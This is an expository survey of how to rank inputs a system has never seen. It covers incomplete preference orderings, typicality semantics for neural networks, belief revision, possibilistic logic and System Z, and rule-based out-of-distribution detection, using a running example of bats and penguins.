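When neither of two items ranks above the other, they may be tied or the comparison may be missing, and a small improvement to one of them can show which. Suppose the surveyor may choose between two tickets with the same prize. One wins if the next animal is a bat. The other wins if a ball drawn from an urn of 1,000 balls, 10 of which are red, is red. She favours neither ticket. Somebody then replaces a white ball with an eleventh red one, which improves the urn ticket. If the tickets were tied, she must now prefer the urn ticket, so if she still favours neither, the comparison was missing.

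In symbols, let u⁺ be a slight improvement on u:

- If u and v are tied and u⁺ is better than u, then u⁺ is better than v.
- If u and v are incomparable and u⁺ is better than u, then u⁺ and v may still be incomparable.

The philosopher Joseph Raz used this test in 1986 to identify what he called incommensurable options, such as two very different careers. Ruth Chang and others later developed it into the "small improvement argument".

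One objection is that people overlook small differences. In 1956 the psychologist Duncan Luce described somebody who can't taste the difference between two cups of coffee when one has a single extra grain of sugar. The urn example avoids this problem because the surveyor knows that 11 red balls are better than 10. John Broome has developed another objection, that "better than" may be vague, so that it is indeterminate whether one option is better. On that account the ordering is still not complete in the ordinary sense.

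A Bayesian can deny that the surveyor should be undecided. The add-one estimate for bats is equivalent to 9.3 red balls, so she should take the urn ticket at 10 red balls and the bat ticket at 9. But that estimate depends on how many features her table has. With a fourth feature, the estimate would be equivalent to 8.6 red balls, and she should take the urn ticket at 9 as well.

### Incomplete orderings and choice

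Economists usually assume completeness, which means that a person given any two options either prefers one or is indifferent. Robert Aumann questioned this in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), arguing that the axiom describes real people badly and is hard to defend as a requirement of rationality. He showed that much of utility theory still holds without it. A utility function can still give preferred options higher numbers, but a higher number no longer implies a preference, because the function also assigns numbers to options the person can't compare.

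Later work replaced the single function with a set. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok (2004) represented an incomplete preference by many utility functions, where one option is at least as good as another only when its utility is at least as high under every function. Truman Bewley had used a set of probability distributions in a similar way in 1986. His decision-maker prefers a new option to the status quo only if its expected utility is higher under every distribution.

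The same rule turns a credal set into a partial preorder on possible worlds. One world is at least as plausible as another if every distribution in the set gives it at least as high a probability. Suppose every distribution gives flying birds at least 50%, while bats range from 0 to 3% and ordinary penguins from 0.1% to 5%. Flying birds then rank above both. If some distributions give bats a higher probability than penguins and others do the reverse, bats and penguins are unranked relative to each other.

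The standard reply is that choice forces a ranking, since the surveyor has to take one of the tickets and an observer can treat her choice as her preference. Amartya Sen answered that choosing doesn't require a complete ranking. An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every alternative, and maximal if no alternative is better. A donkey that can't compare two haystacks has no optimal haystack, but both are maximal, and eating either is better than starving. A single choice between maximal options therefore doesn't reveal a preference.

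Leaving options unranked is harder to defend when choices are repeated. Suppose the surveyor holds the ticket for the urn with 11 red balls. She swaps it for the bat ticket, which she doesn't rank as worse, and then swaps that for the ticket for the urn with 10 red balls, which she doesn't rank as worse than the bat ticket. She now has a worse ticket than the one she started with. She can avoid this by refusing any option worse than one she has already given up, but then she has to remember her earlier choices. An incomplete ordering therefore needs a careful decision rule, and perhaps an option to abstain, but she still lacks the evidence about bats that she would need to rank the bat ticket.

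### Typicality in a multilayer perceptron

Whether an ordering should cover unseen inputs also matters when researchers describe a trained network in logic. *From Common Sense Reasoning to Neural Network Models through Multiple Preferences* (Giordano, Gliozzi and Theseider Dupré, 2021) describes two kinds of network this way. The first is the multilayer perceptron, in which layers of units pass numbers forward. Each unit multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds the results and applies an activation function to the sum.

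They associate a concept with every unit. A unit that responds to horses, for example, gets the concept "horse". If y_k(x) is the output of unit k for input x, and C_k is its concept, then

x belongs to C_k if y_k(x) ≠ 0

x is more typical of C_k than x′ is if y_k(x) > y_k(x′)

The model orders only inputs that the network has received, in training or afterwards. Inputs that leave a unit inactive are tied at the bottom of that unit's ordering. The cut-off for inactivity can be 0.5 instead of 0, which matters for sigmoid units because their output is never exactly 0.

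A researcher can then check two kinds of statement on this domain: "Every C is a D", which must hold for all members of C, and "Typical Cs are Ds", which must hold only for the most typical members and so allows exceptions. To find the typical members of a combined concept, such as employed students, the researcher merges the orderings for the separate concepts. Under the Pareto rule, x is more typical than x′ overall if it is more typical for at least one concept and no less typical for any other. *Weighted defeasible knowledge bases and a multipreference semantics* (Giordano and Theseider Dupré, 2020) also uses this rule.

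The merged ordering can have gaps even though each unit's own ordering has none. *An ASP approach for reasoning on neural networks* (Giordano and Theseider Dupré, 2022) gives an example with weighted rules. A typical bird flies (+20), has wings (+50) and has feathers (+50). A typical penguin is a bird (+100), flies (−70) and is black (+50). Reddy is a red bird that flies. Opus doesn't fly, is black to degree 0.8 and counts as a bird to degree 0.8. Both have wings and feathers. Multiplying each weight by the degree to which the animal has the property, then adding the results, gives these scores.

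| | Typicality as a bird | Typicality as a penguin |
|---|---|---|
| Reddy | 120 | 30 |
| Opus | 100 | 120 |

Reddy is the more typical bird and Opus the more typical penguin, so the Pareto rule doesn't rank either above the other. These comparisons conflict even though the model already contains all the relevant information about both animals. More observations therefore wouldn't settle the question, but a rule for weighing typicality as a bird against typicality as a penguin would. The bat, by contrast, isn't in the domain at all, and observations could help to place it.

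The weights in this example work like connection weights in a network. A connection of weight w from unit j to unit k becomes the rule "typical C_k are C_j", with weight w. The total weight of the rules for an input equals the sum that unit k computes before applying its activation function. If that function is increasing, total weight and output put the inputs in the same order. Giordano and colleagues report a proof that the network's outputs form a model of these rules, provided that the activation functions are increasing and their values are above 0 and at most 1. The proof works for any domain of inputs, so the mathematics does not require researchers to leave out inputs that the network has never received. The network would compute an output for a bat if given one as input.

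### Typicality in a self-organising map

The second kind of network, the self-organising map, comes from the Finnish researcher Teuvo Kohonen. Its units lie on a grid, and each has a list of numbers as long as the input. For each training input, the map finds the unit whose numbers are closest, called the best-matching unit, and shifts the numbers of that unit and its grid neighbours slightly towards the input. After training, similar inputs have best-matching units in the same area of the grid.

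Giordano and colleagues order inputs by a relative distance, which Valentina Gliozzi and Kim Plunkett had proposed to explain how people extend a category to new examples:

rd(y, C) = D(y, C) / R(C)

D(y, C) is the distance from input y to the nearest unit that was the best match for a training example of category C. R(C) is the largest distance from any training example of C to its own best-matching unit. Dividing D(y, C) by R(C) gives a relative distance, so a category with varied examples can include inputs from further away. An input belongs to C if its relative distance is no greater than that of the furthest training example, and a smaller relative distance makes it more typical. The domain is the set of all possible inputs, which the paper assumes to be finite.

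Suppose a map for the animal data has three units. With the features in the order bird, penguin, flies, the units are at (1, 0, 1), (1, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 0). The first is the best match for flying birds, the second for flightless birds and ordinary penguins, and the third for dogs. The largest distance from any bird to its best-matching unit is 0.5, which gives these relative distances from the category "bird":

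| World | In the training data | Relative distance from "bird" |
|---|---|---|
| flying bird | yes | 0 |
| flightless bird, not a penguin | yes | 1 |
| ordinary penguin | yes | 1 |
| bat | no | 2 |
| flying penguin | no | 2 |
| dog | yes | 2.24 |
| flightless penguin, not a bird | no | 2.24 |
| flying penguin, not a bird | no | 2.83 |

The map accepts the three observed kinds of bird and rejects everything else. It also ranks every unseen world, and it ties the bat with the flying penguin. No observation supports this tie, which comes from the geometry because each differs from a flying bird in exactly one feature. Because the domain includes the units' own lists of numbers, the map also counts (1, 0.5, 0) as a perfectly typical bird, although no animal has a penguin value of 0.5.

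### Statements that hold only on the observed inputs

The choice of domain affects which statements a researcher can verify. Suppose a multilayer perceptron has an input unit for each animal feature, and a researcher treats each unit as a concept. "Everything that flies is a bird" is true on the observed domain because the only fliers in it are birds. Adding the bat makes the statement false whatever the network's weights are, because both concepts belong to input units, which the weights don't affect.

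"Typical fliers are birds" remains true even though bats fly. Under the Pareto rule, a flying bird is more typical overall than a bat because it scores higher on "bird" and the same on the other two features. But if we add all eight worlds to the domain, the flying penguin becomes the most typical. It activates all three input units, so it is at least as typical as every other world for each concept and more typical for at least one. "Typical birds are penguins" would then be true in the model because of an animal that doesn't exist. This is a good reason not to extend such an ordering automatically to every possible input.

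Another solution within the logic is to ask whether the network's weighted rules entail a statement, meaning that it holds in every model of those rules, instead of checking it on one domain. Since the proof works for any domain, one of the models includes the bat. The rules therefore don't entail "Everything that flies is a bird", even though it holds for all the inputs observed so far. Reporting entailment separately from truth on the observed inputs would avoid treating the bat's absence as evidence against it.

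Computing entailment is much harder than checking a fixed list. In 2021, Giordano and colleagues wrote that it was still an open problem whether any algorithm could always decide entailment when degrees of membership can be any number from 0 to 1. Giordano and Theseider Dupré restrict the degrees to finitely many values, such as tenths, and use a logic-programming method to check properties of some small trained networks.

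Some networks learn a ranking directly from frequencies, which leaves no way to mark a case as unranked. Blanchette, McCane and colleagues (2014), in *Representing Symbolic Logic in an Artifical Neural Network*, tested this on imaginary rooms with three to six yes/no features, such as whether a heater is on. More plausible states of a room occurred more often in the training data. The least plausible states occurred once in half the training sets and never in the other half. A learner that has only these frequencies can't tell whether a state was ranked last or not ranked at all.

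The experimenters trained Boltzmann machines, whose units switch on and off at random so that the network visits states with roughly the frequencies it has learned. In the rooms with three and four features, the average error per state was about 2 percentage points or less. Results were mixed with five and six features. Multilayer perceptrons did much worse, with average errors of 8 to 10 points in the four-feature room. The Boltzmann machines sometimes favoured one of two states that should have been tied, which the experimenters attribute to dependencies between the features.

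### A binary network as a belief set

Aravanis considers binary networks, which take inputs of 0 or 1 and use a threshold to turn their output into 0 or 1. Such a network computes a Boolean function, which assigns 0 or 1 to every possible combination of inputs. He treats each combination as a possible world. The network's belief set consists of all the sentences that are true in every world with output 1.

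In his first example, a network with three inputs learns to output 1 when at least two inputs are 1. The training data contain all eight combinations, so none is unseen. At the first stage he reports, the network outputs 1 for every combination and is right half the time. Its belief set rules out no world and therefore contains only logical truths. At the second stage the network rules out (0, 0, 0), which corresponds to the belief that at least one input is 1. At the third it also rules out (0, 0, 1), and at the fourth it gets all eight combinations right. The starting point depends on the random initial weights. If the network had started by outputting 0 for every combination, no world would have remained and the belief set would have been contradictory.

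The network that distinguishes a handwritten 0 from a handwritten 1 has the same kind of belief set, but far less evidence for it. Over five reported stages, its accuracy on the 30 training images rose from 43% to 97%, or 29 correct answers. The belief set also classifies all the other 2^100 possible patterns, including random noise. There are 2^(2^100) Boolean functions of 100 inputs. Correct labels for 30 different images would rule out all but about one in a billion of them, leaving 2^(2^100 − 30). Training picks one function, and the resulting belief set does not record which of its classifications came from labels.

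This reading also treats a label as a judgement of plausibility. The worlds in the belief set are the patterns that the network labels 1, so a clear handwritten 0 is excluded in the same way as noise that the network happens to label 0. The label doesn't show whether a pattern resembles the training data. This causes no problem for the "at least two" network, because it only had to learn the Boolean function. For the digit network, restricting the domain to the tested images would keep evidence separate from extrapolation, but it would exclude nearly every image that the network will receive in use.

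### Why belief revision asks for a complete ordering

The standard theory of belief revision does not allow a system to leave worlds out. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published it in 1985, and it is known as AGM after their initials. It consists of postulates about K \* A, the belief set that results when a system with belief set K learns the sentence A. Aravanis lists eight, of which these matter most here:

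- K \* A contains A.
- If A is consistent, K \* A is consistent.
- If A does not contradict K, the system adds A to its beliefs and draws the consequences.
- If K \* A does not rule out B, then K \* (A and B) contains everything that follows from K \* A together with B.

In 1991 Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon showed that a revision method satisfies the full set of postulates exactly when it has a total preorder on all possible worlds for every belief set K and, when revising K by A, keeps the most plausible worlds in which A is true. The preorder must be faithful to K, meaning that if K is consistent, the most plausible worlds are exactly those that K allows.

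The ordering has to cover every world, however implausible, because the system may learn any consistent sentence. Suppose it learns a sentence that is true only of the bat. Its new beliefs must contain that sentence and be consistent, so they must describe a bat. If a model's domain omits the bat, no world in it makes the sentence true, and the model can't form those beliefs.

The ordering has to be total for a related reason. Suppose the system learns only that one of two worlds, u or v, is the case. Consistency requires it to keep u, v or both. Keeping just one ranks that world higher. Keeping both looks like a tie, and the last postulate in the list makes it behave like one in later comparisons, so there is no separate outcome for "cannot compare".

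The postulates allow a system to tie all the worlds that K excludes, which is called full-meet revision. But Aravanis points out that the system then loses all its earlier beliefs when new information contradicts K. The ties also erase earlier comparisons. Suppose a system believes that an animal is a flying bird and then learns that it is an ostrich. Full-meet revision now ties the flying bird with the flying penguin, although the flying bird used to be more plausible and the new information rules out both. This violates Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl's condition for repeated revision that worlds excluded by the new information should keep their order. Less drastic methods, including learning by improvement operators, keep more of the earlier ordering.

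### Revision with a partial order

Katsuno and Mendelzon also characterized revision with partial preorders, replacing the last postulate in the list with two weaker ones. First, if learning A would make the system believe B, and learning B would make it believe A, then both revisions must give the same beliefs. Second, anything the system would believe after learning "A or B" must follow from the beliefs it would have after learning A combined with those it would have after learning B. A method satisfies this version exactly when it keeps the most plausible worlds under a faithful partial preorder.

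In the animal example, suppose the system believes that an animal belongs to one of the four observed kinds, and a biologist adds that, among the unseen worlds, a flying penguin is more plausible than a flying penguin that is not a bird. In a total preorder, the bat must then be less plausible than the flying penguin, more plausible than the flying penguin that is not a bird, or both. A partial preorder can accept the biologist's comparison and leave the bat uncompared with either.

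Leaving unseen inputs unranked can make a system's conclusions depend on whether it learns facts together or separately. Suppose it learns that an animal flies and is either a penguin or not a bird. Three possibilities fit: a bat, a flying penguin that is a bird, and a flying penguin that is not a bird. The system drops the third because the second outranks it. If it then learns that the animal is not a bird, only the bat remains, so it concludes that the animal is not a penguin. But if it learns both facts at once, the bat and the flying penguin that is not a bird both fit. Neither outranks the other, so the system can't rule out a penguin.

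The postulate that Katsuno and Mendelzon dropped prevents this. Giordano and Theseider Dupré note that a corresponding principle, rational monotonicity, can fail for their merged typicality ordering because that ordering is also only partial. A defender of partial orders can reply that the cautious conclusion is the right one. The system dropped the world with a flying penguin that is not a bird only because another world outranked it, and that other world is ruled out once the animal turns out not to be a bird. On this account, the two-step revision is at fault because it does not record why it dropped a world.

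Even this version cannot leave the bat entirely unranked, because faithfulness requires every world that K allows to be more plausible than every world it excludes. If K allows only the four observed kinds, the bat ranks below all of them, though it can remain uncompared with the other unseen worlds. A modeller could drop faithfulness and leave the bat uncompared with everything, but then no world could outrank it. The system would keep the bat as a candidate whenever new information allowed it, as if the bat were among the most plausible worlds. Leaving the bat out of the domain has the opposite effect, because the system then checks every general statement as though bats did not exist.

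## The view that unseen inputs should be ranked by rules or likeness

A naturalist who has never visited the surveyor's region can still rank its unseen animals. She knows that bats live in most parts of the world, that no living penguin can fly, and that every penguin is a bird. If somebody reports an animal that flies and is not a bird, she will think of a bat before a penguin. None of this knowledge comes from the 100 records. Supporters of this view want a system to use such knowledge where it exists, and otherwise to judge an unseen input by its likeness to known cases.

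Supporters of this view argue that every system that generalizes already makes some assumption about unseen inputs. In Aravanis's digit experiment, the 30 labelled images left an enormous number of ways to classify the other patterns, so the choice between them had to depend on something besides the data. In a neural network, it depends on the architecture and the training procedure, which are hard to inspect. People can at least read and correct a written rule or a stated measure of likeness.

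### Possibilistic logic

Possibilistic logic works with weighted belief bases, in which a sentence of weight α is certain at least to degree α. Benferhat, Dubois and colleagues (1999), in *Possibilistic logic bases and possibilistic graphs*, define the grade of a possible world w as

π(w) = 1 − (the highest weight among the sentences that w violates)

A world that violates no sentences gets grade 1. Otherwise, its grade depends only on the highest weight among the sentences it violates, so violating ten weak sentences is no worse than violating just the strongest of them.

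Many other sets of grades would fit the weights. For example, a system could lower the bat's grade to 0.5 without contradicting any sentence about penguins. The principle of minimum specificity rules this out by giving every world the highest grade that the sentences allow, so any world they do not exclude stays fully possible. Dubois and Prade defend the principle by arguing that assigning any lower grade would mean claiming information that nobody has supplied.

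Suppose the naturalist writes down "birds fly" with weight 0.3, "penguins do not fly" with weight 0.9, and "penguins are birds" with weight 1.

| World | Sentences violated | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| flying bird | none | 1 |
| dog | none | 1 |
| flightless bird, not a penguin | birds fly (0.3) | 0.7 |
| ordinary penguin | birds fly (0.3) | 0.7 |
| bat | none | 1 |
| flying penguin | penguins do not fly (0.9) | 0.1 |
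| flightless penguin, not a bird | penguins are birds (1) | 0 |
| flying penguin, not a bird | penguins do not fly (0.9), penguins are birds (1) | 0 |

The bat, the flying penguin and the penguin that is not a bird now have three different grades, although none appeared in the survey. If the system learns that an animal flies and is not a bird, it can conclude that the animal is not a penguin. Under the add-one rule, a bat and a penguin were equally likely.

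The system can draw such conclusions without listing the worlds. It adds the new fact with weight 1 and, if the base is now inconsistent, deletes sentences from the lowest weight upwards until the rest are consistent. For example, if it learns that an animal is a penguin, the three sentences imply that the animal both flies and does not fly. Deleting "birds fly" removes the contradiction, and the system concludes that the animal is a bird that does not fly. According to Benferhat and colleagues, a base with n different weights needs about log₂ n consistency checks, so 1,000 weights would need about ten.

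This procedure can delete too much. Suppose the base also contains "birds have wings" with weight 0.3. The system deletes that sentence along with "birds fly", so it cannot conclude that a penguin has wings, even though the sentence about wings did not contribute to the contradiction. Kuželka, Davis and Schockaert (2015), in *Encoding Markov Logic Networks in Possibilistic Logic*, call this the drowning effect. The system would have kept the sentence about wings if its weight had been 0.5.

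### System Z

The order of the weights also matters. If the naturalist had given "birds fly" 0.9 and "penguins do not fly" 0.3, the flying penguin would get grade 0.7 and the ordinary penguin 0.1, so the system would conclude that penguins fly. Judea Pearl's System Z, published in 1990, avoids this mistake by computing the priorities from the rules themselves, treating each rule as a default with exceptions, such as "birds usually fly".

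The procedure sorts the rules into levels. A rule goes on level 0 if some world meets its condition and its conclusion without violating any rule on the list. "Birds fly" passes because a flying bird that is not a penguin violates no rule. Both penguin rules fail because a penguin that obeyed every rule would be a bird, and so would have to both fly and not fly. The procedure then sets "birds fly" aside and repeats the test with the remaining rules. An ordinary penguin satisfies both, so they go on level 1.

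A world that violates no rule has rank 0. Any other world ranks one above the highest level among the rules it violates. The flying bird, the dog and the bat therefore have rank 0. The ordinary penguin and the other flightless bird violate only the level-0 rule, so they have rank 1. The flying penguin and both penguins that are not birds have rank 2. Komo and Beierle gave the same ranks for a slightly longer list of rules.

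Dubois and Prade reach the same ordering from possibility theory. They read "birds usually fly" as the constraint

Π(bird and flies) > Π(bird and does not fly)

and then place every world as high as the constraints permit. With three levels, they would assign grades of 1, 2/3 and 1/3, though they add that the spacing is only a convenience.

The weighted base and System Z both rank the bat as plausible as a flying bird, and a flying penguin as less plausible than an ordinary one. The weighted base excludes penguins that are not birds, while System Z gives them the same rank as the flying penguin. System Z also has the drowning problem. If we add "birds usually have wings" to the list, it goes on level 0 with "birds fly", and a flightless penguin gets rank 1 whether or not it has wings.

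Penalty logic avoids this by adding up the penalties for all the rules that a world violates. If breaking either rule about birds carries a penalty of 1, a world where the penguin is flightless but has wings scores 1 and a world where it is flightless and wingless scores 2, so the system infers that the penguin has wings. But the result depends on the sizes of the penalties as well as their order, so whoever sets them has to justify the numbers.

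### Possibility from frequencies

A system can also calculate possibility grades from the survey's counts. Dubois and Prade require that no statement be more probable than it is possible, so Π(A) must be at least P(A) for every A. The tightest grades that meet this condition come from sorting the worlds by frequency and giving each the total frequency of itself and everything rarer:

| World | Frequency | Grade |
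|---|---|---|
| flying bird | 0.70 | 1 |
| dog | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| flightless bird, not a penguin | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| ordinary penguin | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| each unseen world | 0 | 0 |

Dividing every frequency by the largest one, which seems simpler, can break the condition. The dog would get 0.20/0.70, or 0.286, so the statement "this is not a flying bird" would have possibility 0.286, less than its frequency of 0.30.

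Either way, the bat gets 0, whereas the rules gave it 1, because the conversion treats whatever nobody has observed as impossible.

Allowing for the small sample does not necessarily help. Dubois and Prade describe a method by Luis de Campos and Juan Huete that first puts an interval around each observed frequency p, using p ± c√(p(1 − p)/N), where N is the number of records and c depends on the confidence level. For the bat, p is 0, so both ends of the interval are 0. An exact 95% bound would allow bats a share of up to about 3%, giving them a small positive grade.

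### Keeping knowledge and observations apart

Didier Dubois, Petr Hájek and Henri Prade proposed a two-sided, or bipolar, account in 2000 that keeps both kinds of information. Knowledge sets an upper limit on each world's grade by ruling things out. Observations set a lower limit by showing that things can happen. The lower limit uses a measure called guaranteed possibility:

Δ(A) = the lowest grade among the worlds where A is true

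If Δ(A) is at least β, every world in which A is true is possible at least to degree β. Ordinary possibility instead takes the highest degree among those worlds, so one plausible world is enough to make A plausible. For the lower limits, Dubois and Prade apply the reverse of minimum specificity and give each world the lowest degree that the observations permit.

Suppose the surveyor decides that one record guarantees a grade of 0.7. The naturalist's three sentences supply the upper limits.

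| World | Guaranteed by records | Allowed by rules |
|---|---|---|
| flying bird | 0.7 | 1 |
| dog | 0.7 | 1 |
| flightless bird, not a penguin | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| ordinary penguin | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| bat | 0 | 1 |
| flying penguin | 0 | 0.1 |
| penguins that are not birds | 0 | 0 |

The bat is neither guaranteed nor ruled out. A single grade cannot express this, because a grade of 1 makes the bat look as well established as a flying bird and a grade of 0 makes it look impossible. People who would leave unseen inputs unranked can accept the middle column, which treats the bat and the flying penguin alike, while the right-hand column still separates the two animals.

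A new rule can only lower an upper limit, and a new record can only raise a lower one. If the surveyor records a bat, its lower limit rises to 0.7, and nothing else has to change. If she records a flying penguin, its lower limit of 0.7 exceeds its upper limit of 0.1, so either the record or the rule must be wrong. The surveyor can therefore tell a novelty from a contradiction. She also can't choose freely which grade a record guarantees. If it guaranteed grade 1, the ordinary penguin would already contradict "birds fly".

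### Belief bases learned from data

Experts rarely have time to write every rule. Kuželka, Davis and Schockaert (2016), in *Stratified Knowledge Bases as Interpretable Probabilistic Models (Extended Abstract)*, start from a density estimation tree, which divides the possible worlds by a series of yes/no questions. All worlds at the end of a branch share a probability p. If α describes the branch, the method adds the sentence "not α" with weight 1 − p. Each world violates only the sentence for its own branch, so its possibility grade equals its probability in the tree.

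The probability of an unseen world depends on the questions in the tree. Suppose a tree for the survey does not divide the animals that are not birds. The four worlds in that branch split a probability of 0.20 equally, so the bat, the dog and the two penguins that are not birds each get 0.05. If the tree also divides these animals by whether they fly, the flying branch contains no records. The base then includes the rule "whatever flies is a bird" with weight 1, and the bat gets 0. Rules learned from the survey therefore cannot supply knowledge that was missing from it.

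Ranking by rules does supply a list that an expert can check. Kuželka and colleagues give the example of a learned rule that Antarctic birds do not fly. An expert who knows that albatrosses live in Antarctica can delete it. An expert can also reverse the order of two rules. But if the grades have to remain probabilities, the system must then recalculate the weights so that the probabilities of the worlds still sum to 1.

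The method also shortens the base by removing redundant sentences and merging weights. Cutting a base to 10% of its original size usually did not make its predictions of the most probable worlds significantly less accurate. Merging the highest weights makes the least probable worlds indistinguishable, which Kuželka and colleagues note often matters little in applications. It would matter for ranking unseen inputs, because most of them are among those worlds.

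In *Induction of Interpretable Possibilistic Logic Theories from Relational Data*, Kuželka, Davis and Schockaert (2017) extended the approach to facts about relationships, such as which professor advises which student. Their program first lists the hard rules, which are short general statements with no counterexample in the training data. It then searches for if-then rules that predict facts, and keeps a rule if adding it makes the training data more probable. They compared the results with Markov logic networks, which also attach weights to logical formulas but add the weights together. In the tests, each system received some facts about people or proteins that were absent from the training data and had to predict the rest.

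| Data | Possibilistic base made fewer errors with |
|---|---|
| University computer science department | up to about 250 given facts |
| Yeast proteins | up to about 1,500 given facts |

With more facts than that, the Markov logic networks did better. Kuželka and colleagues explain that such networks can combine many weak pieces of evidence, which a method that uses only the strongest violated rule cannot do. The possibilistic bases were 10 to 100 times faster on the university data. The protein comparison was not very demanding, because the Markov logic network had learned little except how common each kind of fact was and that protein interactions go both ways.

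These tests show that learned rules can carry over to unfamiliar individuals of familiar kinds, but not that they can handle new kinds. The base for the university contained 116 hard rules, each treating a combination as impossible because it never occurred in the training data.

### Rules in an out-of-distribution detector

A system has to extract features such as "is a bird" from a photograph before it can apply any rules. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Logical Reasoning* (Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier, 2024) does this with a separate neural network for each concept. For German traffic signs, one network predicts the type of sign, another its colour and a third its shape. A logic program then checks whether the three predictions are consistent with rules, such as that a stop sign must be a red octagon. The rules allow 43 of the 1,720 possible combinations of type, colour and shape,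 one for each type of sign.

The detector flags any image for which the networks' answers break a rule. If the answers are consistent, it uses the highest softmax probability from each network as a measure of confidence. One unrelated image received the label "priority road" with 100% confidence. Priority road signs are yellow squares, but the colour network had predicted red, so the detector flagged the image and could report why.

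Kirchheim and colleagues tested the detector on traffic signs, 33 types of fruit and 16 classes of primate. The fruit rules gave each fruit's colour. The primate rules came from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and included "every gibbon is a lesser ape" and "no ape is a monkey". The table shows AUROC, averaged over several collections of OOD images and ten training runs.

| Detector | Traffic signs | Fruit | Primates |
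|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of one network | 0.9904 | 0.9640 | 0.9495 |
| Average confidence of all concept networks | 0.9977 | 0.9819 | 0.9589 |
| Rules alone | 0.8608 | 0.7455 | 0.7390 |
| Rules and confidence together | 0.9985 | 0.9851 | 0.9219 |
| ViM, which uses a network's internal features | 0.9696 | 0.9994 | 0.9959 |

On traffic signs, the combination of rules and confidence beat every other method that had no OOD examples to learn from. Most of its advantage over a single network came from using several networks. The rules added 0.0008, which was statistically significant, but any practical benefit would be small. The rules also helped slightly on fruit, though ViM did better, and they made detection worse on primates.

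The rules for primates were correct, so the errors came from the system's eight networks. A mistake by any one of them could make a genuine primate look inconsistent. If each network were right 97% of the time and their errors were independent, all eight would be right only 78% of the time. The classifier had mislabelled 46.8% of the primate images that the system wrongly rejected, compared with 18.6% of all primate images. Rejecting a mislabelled image may be helpful in practice, but a test of OOD detection counts it as an error.

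Unrelated images can also satisfy the rules by accident. The AUROC of 0.8608 for rules alone implies that the pass rate was 72 percentage points higher for genuine signs than for OOD images. If nearly all genuine signs passed, more than a quarter of the OOD images did too, even though the rules allow only 2.5% of the combinations.

Kirchheim and colleagues use only hard rules, and suggest adding probabilistic reasoning because the networks' answers are uncertain. Weighted rules would let a colour the network is unsure about count for less than a definite one, but they would not help with an animal like the bat, which breaks no rule. A consistent input can still come from a source the classifier never trained on, so a grade of 1 does not mean the classifier will label it correctly.

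### Ranking by likeness

When there are no written rules, a system can let each example affect the inputs that resemble it. *Iterated Belief Change as Learning* (Schwind, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) does this with improvement operators from the theory of belief change. Standard AGM revision requires a system to believe each new sentence immediately, so one mislabelled example could overturn everything it had learned. An improvement operator only makes the new sentence somewhat more plausible, and the system believes it after enough repetitions.

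The learner sorts inputs into two classes. It starts with every possible input at rank 0, and a lower rank means that an input more plausibly belongs to the positive class. The ranks therefore describe labels and not how plausible the inputs themselves are. When a positive example arrives, the learner works outwards from it:

1. It adds 1 to the rank of every input except the example.
2. It adds 1 to every input that differs from the example in more than one feature.
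3. It continues with two features, then three, until no inputs are left to raise.

For a positive example, the learner adds to each input's rank the number of features on which the input differs from the example. For a negative example, it instead adds the number of features they share. It then subtracts the lowest rank from every rank, so at least one input always has rank 0.

Suppose the positive class is animals that lay eggs, and the learner first receives a flying bird as a positive example. The ostrich, the bat and the flying penguin each differ from it in one feature and move to rank 1. The dog and the ordinary penguin differ in two features and move to rank 2. The learner then receives a dog as a negative example. The last column shows the ranks after all 100 records, in which every bird lays eggs and no dog does.

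| World | After the flying bird | After the flying bird and the dog | After all 100 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| flying bird | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| flightless bird, not a penguin | 1 | 2 | 80 |
| ordinary penguin | 2 | 2 | 138 |
| dog | 2 | 4 | 180 |
| bat | 1 | 2 | 100 |
| flying penguin | 1 | 0 | 58 |
| flightless penguin, not a bird | 3 | 4 | 238 |
| flying penguin, not a bird | 2 | 2 | 158 |

The learner then picks the threshold that best separates the training examples, taking the median if several do equally well. Here the threshold is 158.5. All the birds in the survey fall below it and the dogs above it, so the learner gets every record right. It also predicts that bats lay eggs, and ranks this as more plausible for a bat than for an ordinary penguin.

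An animal's final rank is the sum of 100 if it is not a bird, 80 if it does not fly and 58 if it is a penguin. The learner therefore cannot represent a rule in which the effect of one feature depends on another. Naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier, has the same limitation because it also adds up a separate contribution from each feature.

Schwind and colleagues compared their learner with eight standard methods on 58 public data sets, which had up to 12,684 examples and 1,203 features. On average, it performed about as well as Naive Bayes and worse than more advanced methods such as neural networks. It had slightly better recall than the others, so it missed fewer positive cases. A classifier can raise its recall by labelling more inputs positive, so this is an advantage mainly where missing a case is worse than raising a false alarm, as in screening for disease. The test data came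 from the same sources as the training data, so the comparison does not show how well the learner handles out-of-distribution inputs.

Unlike many learners, the method gives the same result whatever the order of the examples, and it can calculate any input's rank from its distances to the training examples without storing a rank for every possible input.

### Finding the true world from unreliable reports

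A method that starts with every world at rank 0 should be able to discover that an unseen possibility is real. Schwind, Everaere and Konieczny, in *Truth-Tracking by Iterated Belief Change* (2026), prove that some improvement operators can do this. Suppose one world is true and the system receives a series of reports, each allowing some worlds and excluding others. After each report, the system adds a fixed number x to the rank of every excluded world.

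The proof assumes that each report is more likely to allow the true world than any other given world, by at least ε, and that the random choices of which worlds to allow are independent. Under these assumptions, the probability that the true world alone has the lowest rank approaches 1 as reports accumulate, whatever finite ranks the worlds started with.

The argument follows the gap between the rank of a false world and that of the true world. A report that allows only the true world widens the gap by x, one that allows only the false world narrows it by x, and any other report leaves it unchanged. On average, the gap therefore grows by at least xε per report. If the two worlds start level, a standard inequality limits the chance that the gap is still no larger than C after n reports, provided that nxε is greater than C:

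probability ≤ exp(−(nxε − C)² / (2nx²))

With x = 1, ε = 0.2 and C = 10, the limit is 61% after 100 reports, 11% after 200 and 0.03% after 500. Simulations with 64 worlds converged on the truth faster than one might expect from these figures. With a margin of 0.2, they needed fewer than 50 reports on average.

The sizes of the ranks matter here as well as their order, so a bare ordering of the worlds would lose information. Two reports that favour a bat will put it ahead of a flying bird if it starts one rank behind, but not if it starts five behind. *Expressiveness of Epistemic Spaces for Iterated Belief Change Operators*, by Schwind, Konieczny and Pino Pérez, shows that under the operator that adds 1, any two different ranking functions will lead to different beliefs after some series of reports.

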